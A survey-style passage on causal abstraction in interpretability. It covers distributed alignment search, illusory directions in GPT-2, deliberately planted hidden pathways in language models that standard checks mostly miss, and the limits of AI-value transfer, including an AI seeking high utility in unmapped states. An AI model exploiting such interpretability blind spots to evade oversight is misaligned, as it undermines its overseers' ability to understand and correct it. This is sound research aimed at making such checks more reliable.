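We can define X as "p₁ or p₃" and Y as "p₂ or p₄". The rock then goes through the automaton's states in the right order. As with the clinic's table, this match comes entirely from the definitions someone chose.

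Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, claimed that Putnam's argument fails because it places too weak a requirement on the physical system. Chalmers held that the system must also behave correctly in circumstances that never arise. For automata whose states have several components, he also required a separate part of the system for each component. This second requirement is very close to the cluster condition.

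In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop objected to Chalmers' appeal to circumstances that never arise. Whether or not such circumstances matter for minds, they matter for value transfer, because a certificate has to cover actions the AI could take but never does. Shagrir argued that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers', still allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. Requiring separate parts therefore does not guarantee a single answer.

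*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) points out that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is an even stronger argument of Putnam's kind. The map in the theorem gives the right result for every swap, not just for what actually happens. It also gives each variable its own coordinate. Chalmers' requirement of separate parts excludes little if one can choose the parts after an arbitrary change of coordinates. The theorem is narrower than Putnam's claim in that it covers only algorithms for a task the network already solves.

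### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard are still willing to say that the network implements all of these algorithms. Someone who has the map can set each high-level variable separately and predict the result, and on many accounts a causal claim requires nothing more. They compare the theorem to results that researchers usually welcome, which show that capable agents must have internal models. In their view, the theorem shows that a network can implement an algorithm that is not a good explanation of what the network does.

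They illustrate this with two circuits for the equality task. The ordinary circuit computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then compares the two. The odd circuit computes D₁, which is the same as B₁, and D₂, which is the final answer, then copies D₂ to the output. The odd circuit has no variable for the second pair, but an invertible map can recover B₂, because B₂ is true exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal.

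To set B₁ to false in the odd circuit, an experimenter has to change two mechanisms, so that D₁ is false and D₂ is true exactly when the second pair differs. The output is then the same as when B₁ is set to false in the ordinary circuit. Many people would still deny that the odd circuit compares two separate judgments. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this reluctance reflects what we expect of a good explanation.

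They argue that such a map would give us almost everything we could ask for if we cared only about one fixed list of inputs and outputs. But we usually observe a small sample of a system's behavior and want to predict the rest. We may also want to know how the system will change with further training. Most tasks also have no exact boundary. Suppose a child can solve the equality task with shapes and faces. If she does so by comparing two judgments of sameness, she should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down, provided she can tell them apart. An explanation that depends on a special map for shapes and faces would give no reason to expect this.

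Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore favor maps that use encodings "native to how the system works". They cite an experiment by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to find causal variables in language models. Those variables helped predict whether a model would still answer correctly when the task changed, such as when a question about price ranges used Turkish lira. The experiment supports linear maps because they were useful, without assuming that all encodings are linear.

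Two of their other points are less convincing. They write that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the maps that the theorem describes, even with deep reversible networks. That is true for the first object's identity, but the same kind of map worked almost perfectly on the other two algorithms. They also say nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. But most of the searches they describe used only linear maps, which could not have found one.

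Their account also bears on whether a network can be wrong about something. Suppose the clinic's network treats a few patients with forged discharge notes as recovered. A high-level variable for "recovered" fits the network almost perfectly, while one for "recovered or has a forged note" fits it exactly. If we always choose the better fit, the network never misrepresents anyone's health, because we have redefined the variable to include its mistakes. We can call these cases mistakes only if we prefer the simpler variable even though it fits less well.

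## Can a rotation also find a concept that the network does not use?

Rotations can mislead too, even though the theorem by Sutter and colleagues needs far more flexible maps. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that distributed alignment search (DAS) can find a direction along which swaps change the output as predicted, but that the network does not normally use.

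### How two ineffective directions combine

Suppose one layer of the clinic's network has two neurons. The first, h₁, is 1 if the patient has recovered and −1 otherwise. The second, h₂, is always 0. The layer outputs only h₂, so it passes on no information about the patient.

Take an ill patient as the base, with activations (−1, 0), and a recovered patient as the source, with activations (1, 0). Along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, the base extends −1/√2 and the source 1/√2, so a swap along v adds √2·v = (1, 1) to the base. The table compares this with swapping neurons:

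| Part copied from the source | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (1, 0) | 0 |
| h₂ | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the last swap changes the output. The reverse swap, from an ill source into a recovered base, gives −1. Someone who saw only these results would conclude that the direction encodes recovery.

The direction works because it mixes h₁, which tracks recovery but has no effect, with h₂, which has an effect but never varies. Makelov and colleagues call directions like h₁ causally disconnected and directions like h₂ dormant. The difference in h₁ determines how far the swap moves the activations, and part of that movement is along h₂. Makelov and colleagues prove that equal mixtures have the largest effect. In this example, a direction at an angle α to the h₁ axis changes the output by 2 cos α sin α, which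 peaks at 1 when α is 45°.

Such a direction can exist alongside the pathway that the network uses. In another of their examples, the input x produces hidden activations (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping h₃ changes the output to 5. Swapping the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the activations (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is perfect for both swaps, so it does not distinguish them.

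### The order of names in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small. In their task, which Sutter and colleagues later gave to Pythia models, the correct continuation is the name that appears only once. Other researchers had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads, the components that move information between words, write a signal to the residual stream in layers 7 and 8 that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to choose a name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads but makes no significant contribution.

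They used DAS to find one direction for this signal in the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. They could therefore remove the part of the learned direction that has no effect and repeat the swap. Every part of the residual stream can affect some later component, so there they removed the part of the direction that the three main name-choosing heads do not read.

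The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. A reduction of more than 100% means the model preferred the other name, on average, after the swap.

| Swapped activations | Reduction in preference | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
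| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the part of the MLP's direction that cannot influence the output by itself eliminated most of the direction's effect. Swapping the whole MLP's activations even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual stream's direction kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal, so DAS found a believable direction in the residual stream but a misleading one in the MLP.

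These results come from names, objects, places and a sentence template that were absent from training, so testing on new inputs did not expose the misleading direction. The effect also occurred when the researchers used many directions at once. A 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP reduced the preference by 62%, but by only 17% once they separated its effective and ineffective parts. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, which suggests that such directions depend more on the layer's position in the network than on what it has learned.

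They expect the same effect in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. The MLP's neurons will usually vary with the signal along some direction that does not affect the output, and another direction will write to the part of the residual stream that later components read. DAS can produce the effect by combining these two directions.

### Illusion or cancellation?

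Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Several of the researchers who developed DAS rejected that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They regard such directions as an ordinary feature of distributed representations. Activations vary with the input in many directions, and a network need not confine that variation to the directions that later layers use. A direction that carries information will therefore usually also have an ineffective part.

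Wu and colleagues argue that the test is too strict by applying it to h₃ in the three-unit example, where everyone agrees that h₃ is genuine. After they remove its ineffective part, the swap from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, or 20% of the original effect. But they get this result because the removal leaves a vector shorter than 1, and they swap along it without restoring its length. They expect restoring the length to strengthen their point, but the swap then gives the full 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 when treated the same way, so the test does not reject h₃, but it cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP writes 768 numbers instead of one.

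Their more general objection, that nothing makes one set of variables the right one, is harder to answer. Take the two-neuron layer again and describe it by

g₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and g₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2.

The output is then (g₁ − g₂)/√2. Both new variables track recovery and affect the output, but they are always equal, so their effects cancel. The misleading swap replaces only g₁, which breaks the cancellation. In these variables, g₁ is a real cause whose effect g₂ normally cancels.

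Makelov and colleagues accept that this second description is possible and show that a rotation of their own three-unit example makes the misleading direction look genuine. They still think cancellation is the less likely explanation in GPT-2, because it would have to be almost exact and occur in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, including one with random weights. They also argue that a similar redescription of a real model would have to mix activations from different components, such as attention heads and MLPs, which seem to do different jobs.

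The two sides also disagree about how strong the GPT-2 result is. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and obtained an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and they interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything. They point out that log-odds can fall by half when a probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, which changes no answers. However, GPT-2 normally favors the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in log-odds would lower that to about 6 to 1. Wu and colleagues' own results also show that a component can matter despite a low IIA. Each attention head in layer 8 scored 0% by itself, although the heads together supply much of the signal.

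They make a stronger criticism of a second experiment. In it, Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL complete facts wrongly, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They point out that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it only had to reproduce the source's answer. This criticism does not apply to the experiment with names.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what a successful swap should establish. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that stating the purpose of an explanation resolves the dispute. Swapping g₁ works for someone who wants to control the clinic's output, but it gives the wrong answer to someone who wants to know whether the network relies on this layer to track recovery, because the layer's output is 0 for every patient.

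### Activations that no input produces

The misleading swap leaves the two neurons at (0, 1), a state that no patient produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that such unnatural states are common. They tested DAS, sparse autoencoders, and a method that adds the average difference between two groups of activations. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

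Some of these departures are harmless. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a variable, a swap can create a new combination of values without affecting the computation. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are inactive for natural inputs. In a small example, a network assigns an input to class A if three units add up to more than 0. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to one class-B state raises the total from 0 to 0.5, so the network assigns it to class A, as intended. But all of the 0.5 comes from a unit that is off for every natural member of both classes.

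An intervention of this kind can also pass every test in one context and fail in another. In an extended version of the example, the same change produces class A when a context variable is below 0.75 and an unrelated class C when it is above. The unaltered network produces class C only when the variable is at least 1. In a separate experiment with artificial data, alignments that produced less natural activations also tended to transfer less well to new classes.

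### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful swaps use a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways stay off on every test prompt, so the models' answers to those prompts do not change. They switch on only if an intervention pushes a later layer beyond the range it reaches on those prompts. The researchers then disabled the pathways to see which swaps had depended on them.

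One task was to choose "he" or "she" after an opening such as "The king from Paris said that", and the other was to make verbs agree with their subjects. Some pathways were conspicuous, meaning that they drove individual units outside their normal range. In the concealed ones, every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The table shows the share of successful DAS swaps in which a planted pathway supplied more than half of the model's preference for its answer:

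| Model | Pronouns, conspicuous | Verbs, conspicuous | Pronouns, concealed | Verbs, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 17% | 7% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 16% | 18% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 6% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 25% | 38% |

DAS often uses a hidden pathway when that is easier than using the model's own mechanism. In GPT-2, where the verb signal is strong, DAS mostly used the model's own mechanism. The experiment shows what DAS does when a hidden pathway exists, but not how often training creates one.

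Measuring how far a swap moves activations from natural ones is not enough to catch these cases. On the pronoun task, swaps that succeeded through a planted pathway usually ended up closer to natural activations than genuine successes did, by two standard measures. Liu and Chen suggest that this is because the planted pathways let small changes in activations change the decision, while genuine successes often needed larger ones.

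They also looked for the problem in unmodified models, by forcing later neurons back into their normal ranges and checking how much of the model's preference disappeared. With standard methods, at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended heavily on abnormal neuron activity. The exception was Qwen2.5 7B. When they barred DAS from the direction it would normally find and from the layer's main directions of variation, about 30% of the remaining successes on verbs depended on abnormal activity.

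The low figures are only partly reassuring, because in the models with planted pathways the same check detected 80–94% of the swaps that relied on conspicuous pathways but at most 2.6% of those that relied on concealed ones. The results also do not settle the dispute about MLPs, because Liu and Chen intervened in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer misleading directions than in MLPs.

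### Do clusters of neurons avoid these problems?

Swapping whole neurons avoids the problem in the first example, because h₂ is 0 for every patient and copying it from another patient changes nothing. Swapping along a direction that mixes a constant neuron like h₂ with other neurons can change that neuron's value.

But this protection depends on how the network stores its concepts. Suppose g₁ and g₂ were the neurons. An ill patient would produce (−0.71, −0.71) and a recovered patient (0.71, 0.71), and the output would still be 0 for both. Swapping only the first neuron would give (0.71, −0.71) and an output of 1. A single neuron would then produce the same misleading result without any rotation.

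Swapping neurons can also create unnatural states. Grant and colleagues give the example of natural activations that fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will always produce an activation outside the natural set unless that set is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, every combination of values that the neurons take separately also occurs naturally.

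A search over neurons can also find far too many answers, though it has fewer ways to go wrong because a layer has a finite number of groups of neurons but infinitely many directions. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or". An algorithm can compute this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers tried every way of assigning groups of neurons to the variables of two candidate algorithms and found 159 assignments with a perfect IIA, some for each algorithm.

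They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for parts of the network that could do the task alone. They found 85, and these had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logical operations. Preferring the smallest explanation did not narrow these to one.

The problem grew with network size. In networks trained on various logical operations, increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network on several operations at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four operations did not reduce it further.

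Many of these assignments place the same algorithm in different neurons, so the 3,700 assignments represent fewer distinct algorithms. The tasks also have only four basic inputs, which leaves little evidence to distinguish one algorithm from another. An exhaustive search is impossible in a large network, but Méloux and colleagues examined the last few layers of one that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They found 3,209 parts of those layers that could each do the layers' job alone.

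One way to work with this ambiguity is to test whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm, which is an easier problem. Sun and Toneva (2026) take this approach in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*.

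## What tests make a distributed map count as evidence?

When clusters consist of fixed units, a researcher has to find each concept in variables the network already has. A learned map removes that restriction, so a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can come from the map's own computation, from a pathway the network does not normally use, or from a convenient choice of test inputs. Several tests can rule out some of these explanations, but none rules out all of them.

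### New inputs and untrained networks

The simplest test is to fit the map on some inputs and measure IIA on others. A stricter version holds back whole items, such as names, along with sentence templates, because new sentences made from familiar words are not different enough. This exposes maps that memorize. Sutter and colleagues used it and found that their most flexible maps failed on unfamiliar names in an untrained model. The stricter test does not expose a direction that works for the wrong reason on every input, like the one Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2.

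Another check is to repeat the search on a network with random weights. Any accuracy there comes from the map and the architecture, since the network has learned nothing. Researchers can also randomize a single component, as Makelov and colleagues did with GPT-2's MLP. But a low score on an untrained network does not rule out that the map does part of the task itself on the trained one. Training may only arrange the inputs in a more orderly way, which makes the rest of the task easier for a flexible map.

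### Control tasks

A control task keeps the trained network and replaces the right answers with arbitrary ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised it for probes, which are classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. Their probes read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

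| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes look equally good on the real task, but those with 1,000 hidden units memorize random tags almost as well. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training, did not.

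*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks as unnatural because they use random tags. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so memorization is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although it was the most selective in the paper's other tests. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain no information about random tags. Activations do contain the word's identity, which determines its tag, so low selectivity can result from easily readable word identity as well as from a powerful probe.

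A better control targets the shortcut researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of about 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

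Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, extended control tasks to interventions. They searched for single directions that control a language model's grammar in 29 tasks, such as choosing between "he" and "she". In the control version, the intervention had to produce "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". The table shows the average change in log-odds for Pythia 6.9B:

| Method of finding the direction | Effect on real task | Selectivity |
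|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between group averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Selectivity can exceed the effect if a direction shifts the control answers the wrong way. DAS had by far the largest effect but was less selective than the linear probe in every model with at least 160 million parameters. Arora and colleagues attribute much of DAS's advantage to training with the model's outputs, which the other methods don't use.

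This control keeps the original grouping of inputs, so the direction still has to pick up a real grammatical distinction. It measures how easily a method can force arbitrary outputs, not how easily it can produce a distinction that the network lacks. Average selectivity describes the method, so it cannot show whether a particular direction is genuine.

### Complexity curves and description length

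Researchers can fit a series of increasingly flexible maps and plot IIA against flexibility. Sutter and colleagues could do this by adding layers to their reversible networks or making them wider. If a rotation scores nearly as well as the most flexible map, the extra flexibility explains little of that map's score. If IIA rises only as the map becomes more flexible, the map itself may be performing the computation. A non-linear encoding would also need a flexible map, and plotting the same curve for an untrained network helps to distinguish the two cases.

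However, the curve does not show where to stop. In the task with three pairs of objects, the results favored one algorithm when the maps were rotations and the other when they were small reversible networks.

Description length combines a probe's accuracy and complexity into one number. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a more complicated probe lowers the total only if it saves more bits on the labels than its description adds. According to the paper, this also avoids the tuning that selective probes require.

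Measuring description length would penalize an alignment map that is a lookup table. With 1,000 inputs, there are 999,000 swaps between different inputs, so a table with a yes-or-no entry for each swap takes 999,000 bits, which is no shorter than a list of the results. But a map for the clinic could record W (recovery) and R (the chart) for each input, which takes 2,000 bits, and then apply the algorithm's own short rule. Description length is therefore better at excluding maps that memorize every swap than maps that carry out the algorithm themselves.

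It also matters what is being described. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders are designed to find short descriptions of activations, while its own method is designed to find short descriptions of the parameters used on each input. Researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation, and the paper calls the length of the parameter description "merely a proxy measure" for that.

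### Limits on the size of the subspace

Swapping a whole layer copies every variable at once, so limiting the number of dimensions swapped helps prevent copying too much. BERT's subspace for word entailment, for example, was large enough to store the words themselves. Comparing subspaces of several sizes with random subspaces of the same sizes shows how much of the score comes from size alone.

A small subspace can still mislead. *CausalGym* used single directions, and DAS could still make the models produce "dog" and "give". The misleading subspace in GPT-2's MLP was also one-dimensional. Limiting the subspace to one direction can also be too strict, because the circle that language models use for days of the week needs two dimensions.

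### What an average leaves out

IIA is an average over the swaps that researchers sample. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, instead measure the largest error. They define the distance between a low-level model L and a high-level model H as

d_τ(L, H) = min over τ_U of max over I, u of d(τ(Solve(L_I, u)), Solve(H_ω(I), τ_U(u))).

This distance is the largest difference between the two sides of the commuting condition across all allowed interventions I and contexts u, using the matching τ_U of contexts that makes it smallest. H is a τ-α approximate abstraction if the distance is at most α. If α is 0, H is an exact τ-abstraction. If d is 0 for identical states and 1 for different ones, a single failure makes the distance 1.

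An average gives a much weaker guarantee. If a fraction ε of sampled swaps fail, an intervention that makes up a fraction p of the sample can have a failure rate as high as ε/p, capped at 100%. With an IIA of 99%, an intervention that makes up 1% of the sample could fail every time. IIA places no limit on the error of an intervention that cannot be sampled.

Judging a map by its worst case can also be too strict. One could raise a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a real heater with a fan would not do that. Beckers and colleagues therefore average over contexts and over the likely ways of carrying out each high-level intervention, but still take the worst high-level intervention. In the clinic example, one would average the scores over the source patients used to set W to 1, do the same for every other setting, and report the lowest average.

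Even testing every possible swap would not cover every intervention. Lorenz and Tull define interchange abstraction as a weaker condition than constructive abstraction because it checks only values that the low-level model produces, not other values that an edit might write into the activations.

### Certifying the average

A sample of swaps gives only an estimate of the average score. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adds a margin of error with a statistical guarantee. The guarantee covers the average score over a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, which researchers declare first.

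If the number of tests, n, is fixed in advance, the true average is within

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 tests and 95% confidence, this margin is about 1.9 percentage points. But researchers often watch the results come in and stop when they look good, which invalidates the margin. Asiaee uses margins that hold at every stage of the test at once. The simplest kind is 4.6 points wide on each side after 5,000 tests.

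A tighter kind works like a series of bets. For each possible value of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against that value at odds that are fair if the value is correct. If it is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so researchers can rule out any value against which the gambler reaches $20. In Asiaee's experiments, this method typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests.

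One experiment used a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Asiaee simplified its second hidden layer from 512 units to 256 in several ways, then swapped each remaining unit's value with probability p. The table shows how often the original and simplified networks gave the same answer after matching swaps:

| How the layer was simplified | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
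| Merge units with learned formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With p = 0.1, 64 tests were enough to certify at least 90% agreement for the network in the top row, but no simplified network came close to 90% with p = 0.5. Both results are statistically sound, so a certificate means little unless readers know how severe the swaps were.

A narrow margin does not show that an explanation is the right one either. Asiaee also tested five sets of attention heads, ranging from 3 to 13 heads, that might explain how GPT-2 small chooses names. Restoring each set's normal activations after a disruption recovered 95.9% to 97.2% of the model's normal preference, and all five sets passed a 90% threshold within 118 tests. Asiaee says the method solves the estimation problem but does not settle whether an abstraction captures the right causal structure.

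Ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, a researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one swap in 1,000 would fail. Asiaee's method lets researchers concentrate tests on suspected weak points, then reweight the results to estimate the original average. This helped find failures, but roughly doubled the number of tests needed to certify the best simplified network. Researchers who try several maps and report the best one must also widen the margin of error to account for that choice.

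### Finding the inputs on which an abstraction holds

An average can also hide a pattern in the failures. *Bucketing the Good Apples* looks for that pattern among inputs the network answers correctly. Like Pîslar and colleagues' program, it builds large groups of inputs from successful swaps. It requires swaps to work in both directions for at least 98% of the pairs in a group. It then trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. This step is needed because a group chosen for its successes would naturally have a high score.

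In one test, Gemma 2 2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The high-level variable was the position of the relevant statement in the list. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of input pairs. The variable worked well for the first three positions and the last one, but poorly for the six in between. Among new inputs that a classifier selected by position, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 90%, and it rose to 98% with a classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder.

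The groups can also reveal a missing variable. In the task "(A and B) or C", the 78% alignment for the final answer split the inputs by whether A and B were both true. The researchers added "A and B" as a variable, repeated the procedure on an earlier alignment, and found A. This supported the intended algorithm over "(A or C) and (B or C)", which gives the same answer for every input.

A high score within a group can still be uninformative. The researchers tried to isolate how Llama 3.1 8B represents the language spoken in a city, but overall IIA was only 14.3%. Bucketing produced groups dominated by English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, with an IIA of about 98% in each. But if both cities in a swap have the same language, the answer should not change, so a map that copied nothing would also succeed. The researchers recognized that the alignment had failed to capture language in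 general. Anyone who reports accuracy within a group should check that the high-level variable takes different values there.

### Do separately trained models agree?

An alignment that depends on one network's accidental structure should not reappear in others. One way to check is to transfer edits between networks, as Zaghw and colleagues did with autoencoders, but this requires known variables. Sun and Toneva instead test whether two models share an algorithm that nobody has identified.

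One test compares two models by first making variants of each, with changes only to components that do not affect the task. It then uses linear maps to measure whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other model. The score, called congruity, is close to 1 if these comparisons do not distinguish the models and 0 if each model always resembles its own variant more.

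To check the method, they wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and two count its elements. They built 100 transformers for each. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects broad similarities between algorithms.

Other researchers had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different mechanisms on the task with names. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, though some pairs from different families scored higher than expected.

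Agreement of this kind is weaker evidence than it may seem. All Pythia models learned from the same data in the same order, so they are not fully independent. The method requires researchers to know which components matter for the task, and linear similarity may miss a shared algorithm that is encoded non-linearly. A shared architecture could also produce the same error in several networks, such as the misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues expect in MLPs.

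### Discovering variables without a proposed algorithm

DAS learns its map from the predictions of a chosen algorithm, so training can build that algorithm into the map. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) avoid this by learning the high-level variables from the low-level ones alone. They assume that all causal influence between units passes through a small number of hidden factors, each of which is affected by some units and affects others.

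Units may belong to several factors, so this is less strict than the cluster condition. But each factor must have at least one unit that feeds only that factor and at least one unit that only that factor affects. Saulus and colleagues call these units anchors. A small example shows why they help:

| Unit | Factors it feeds | Units it affects |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | c, d |
| b | 2 | d, e |
| s | 1 and 2 | c, d, e |

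A reader can identify a and b as anchors from the last column alone, because neither of their lists contains a smaller one. The list for s combines the other two. Saulus and colleagues prove that, with anchors, the pattern of connections between units uniquely determines the factors' connections, except for the order of the factors.

In simulations where theory predicted that the factors could be recovered up to scale, the discovered factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Another test used five small networks trained to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. The three discovered factors matched relevant concepts, such as divisibility by 2 and by 3, with an average score of 0.72 on a measure of non-linear correlation, compared with 0.07 for irrelevant concepts, such as divisibility by 7. The match was strong for divisibility by 2 but only 0.32 for divisibility by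 3, which might mean that the networks use a different method.

This approach protects against a map that has learned the researcher's hypothesis, but Saulus and colleagues have to specify the number of factors. They also have not tested whether changing a factor steers a network as expected. Their theorem guarantees only a uniform transformation, which Beckers and Halpern considered too permissive. The clinic's network would also fail the anchor condition, because each of its two neurons carries both W and R. Researchers would still need to find suitable coordinates for rotated encodings first.

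### Which combination does the evidence support?

The tests cover different faults, so a convincing case for a distributed map needs several of them, in roughly this order:

1. Choose the high-level model, the kind of map and the list of interventions before seeing the test results. Start with rotations and small subspaces, and report what more flexible maps add.
2. Repeat the search with random weights, both in the whole network and in the component under study, and with arbitrary output labels.
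3. Test the finished map on unseen items and templates. Report the score for each high-level intervention, with a valid margin of error and at several levels of severity.
4. Look for patterns in the failures, and confirm on new inputs any limits placed on the claim.
5. Repeat the whole procedure on networks with different training data.

None of these studies applied the full combination to one map. A map that passed could still depend on a concealed pathway like those Liu and Chen planted, which their own check almost always missed. It could also fail on interventions that nobody sampled. Because steps 2 to 5 all start from the chosen high-level model, two different algorithms could both pass.

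## What can a value transfer certify under each kind of map?

A map that passes these tests probably reads something the network uses. Whether that is enough for value transfer depends on what the transfer should guarantee. The transferred utility U_L = U_H∘τ could come with any of five guarantees, and a map can provide some of them without the others:

| Guarantee | What it promises | How it could fail in the clinic |
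|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every low-level state has a utility | An edit leaves W at 0.5, and U_H has no value for that |
| Prediction | Both models agree on the utility that results from each listed intervention | The human's model predicts that a treatment works, and the AI's predicts that it does not |
| Separate control | One valued variable can change while the others keep their own mechanisms | Changing the patient's recovery also changes the chart |
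| Ownership | τ reads a concept that the AI itself uses | τ works out W from symptoms that the AI stores but ignores |
| Reach | The other guarantees hold in states nobody tested | τ reads the chart, and every chart in the tests was correct |

Researchers have rarely applied causal abstraction to values. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) applies it to models that contain agents and rewards, but most claims about what a transferred utility would inherit from its map are inferred from results about networks.

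### Giving every state a utility

Coverage is the easiest guarantee to get, although some definitions of abstraction allow τ to be undefined for some states. These gaps are more dangerous in a utility function than in an explanation, because an AI that searches for high utility may end up in those states. Filling the gaps carelessly is no safer, because if U_L is the reading w = (h₁ + h₂)/√2, then activations of (70.7, 70.7) have a utility of 100 for a single patient. Capping the utility at 1 prevents this, but the designer chooses that cap rather than deriving it from the human's model.

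U_L also gives the same utility to all the low-level states that τ merges. Zaghw and colleagues point out that one high-level intervention then has many low-level versions, and choosing among them requires an extra rule. Suppose the human's model of the clinic has no variable for side effects. Every way of making W equal to 1 then has the same transferred utility, so the human's values do not determine whether the patient recovers with damaged kidneys. A better map would not help, because U_H does not distinguish recovery with kidney damage from recovery without it.

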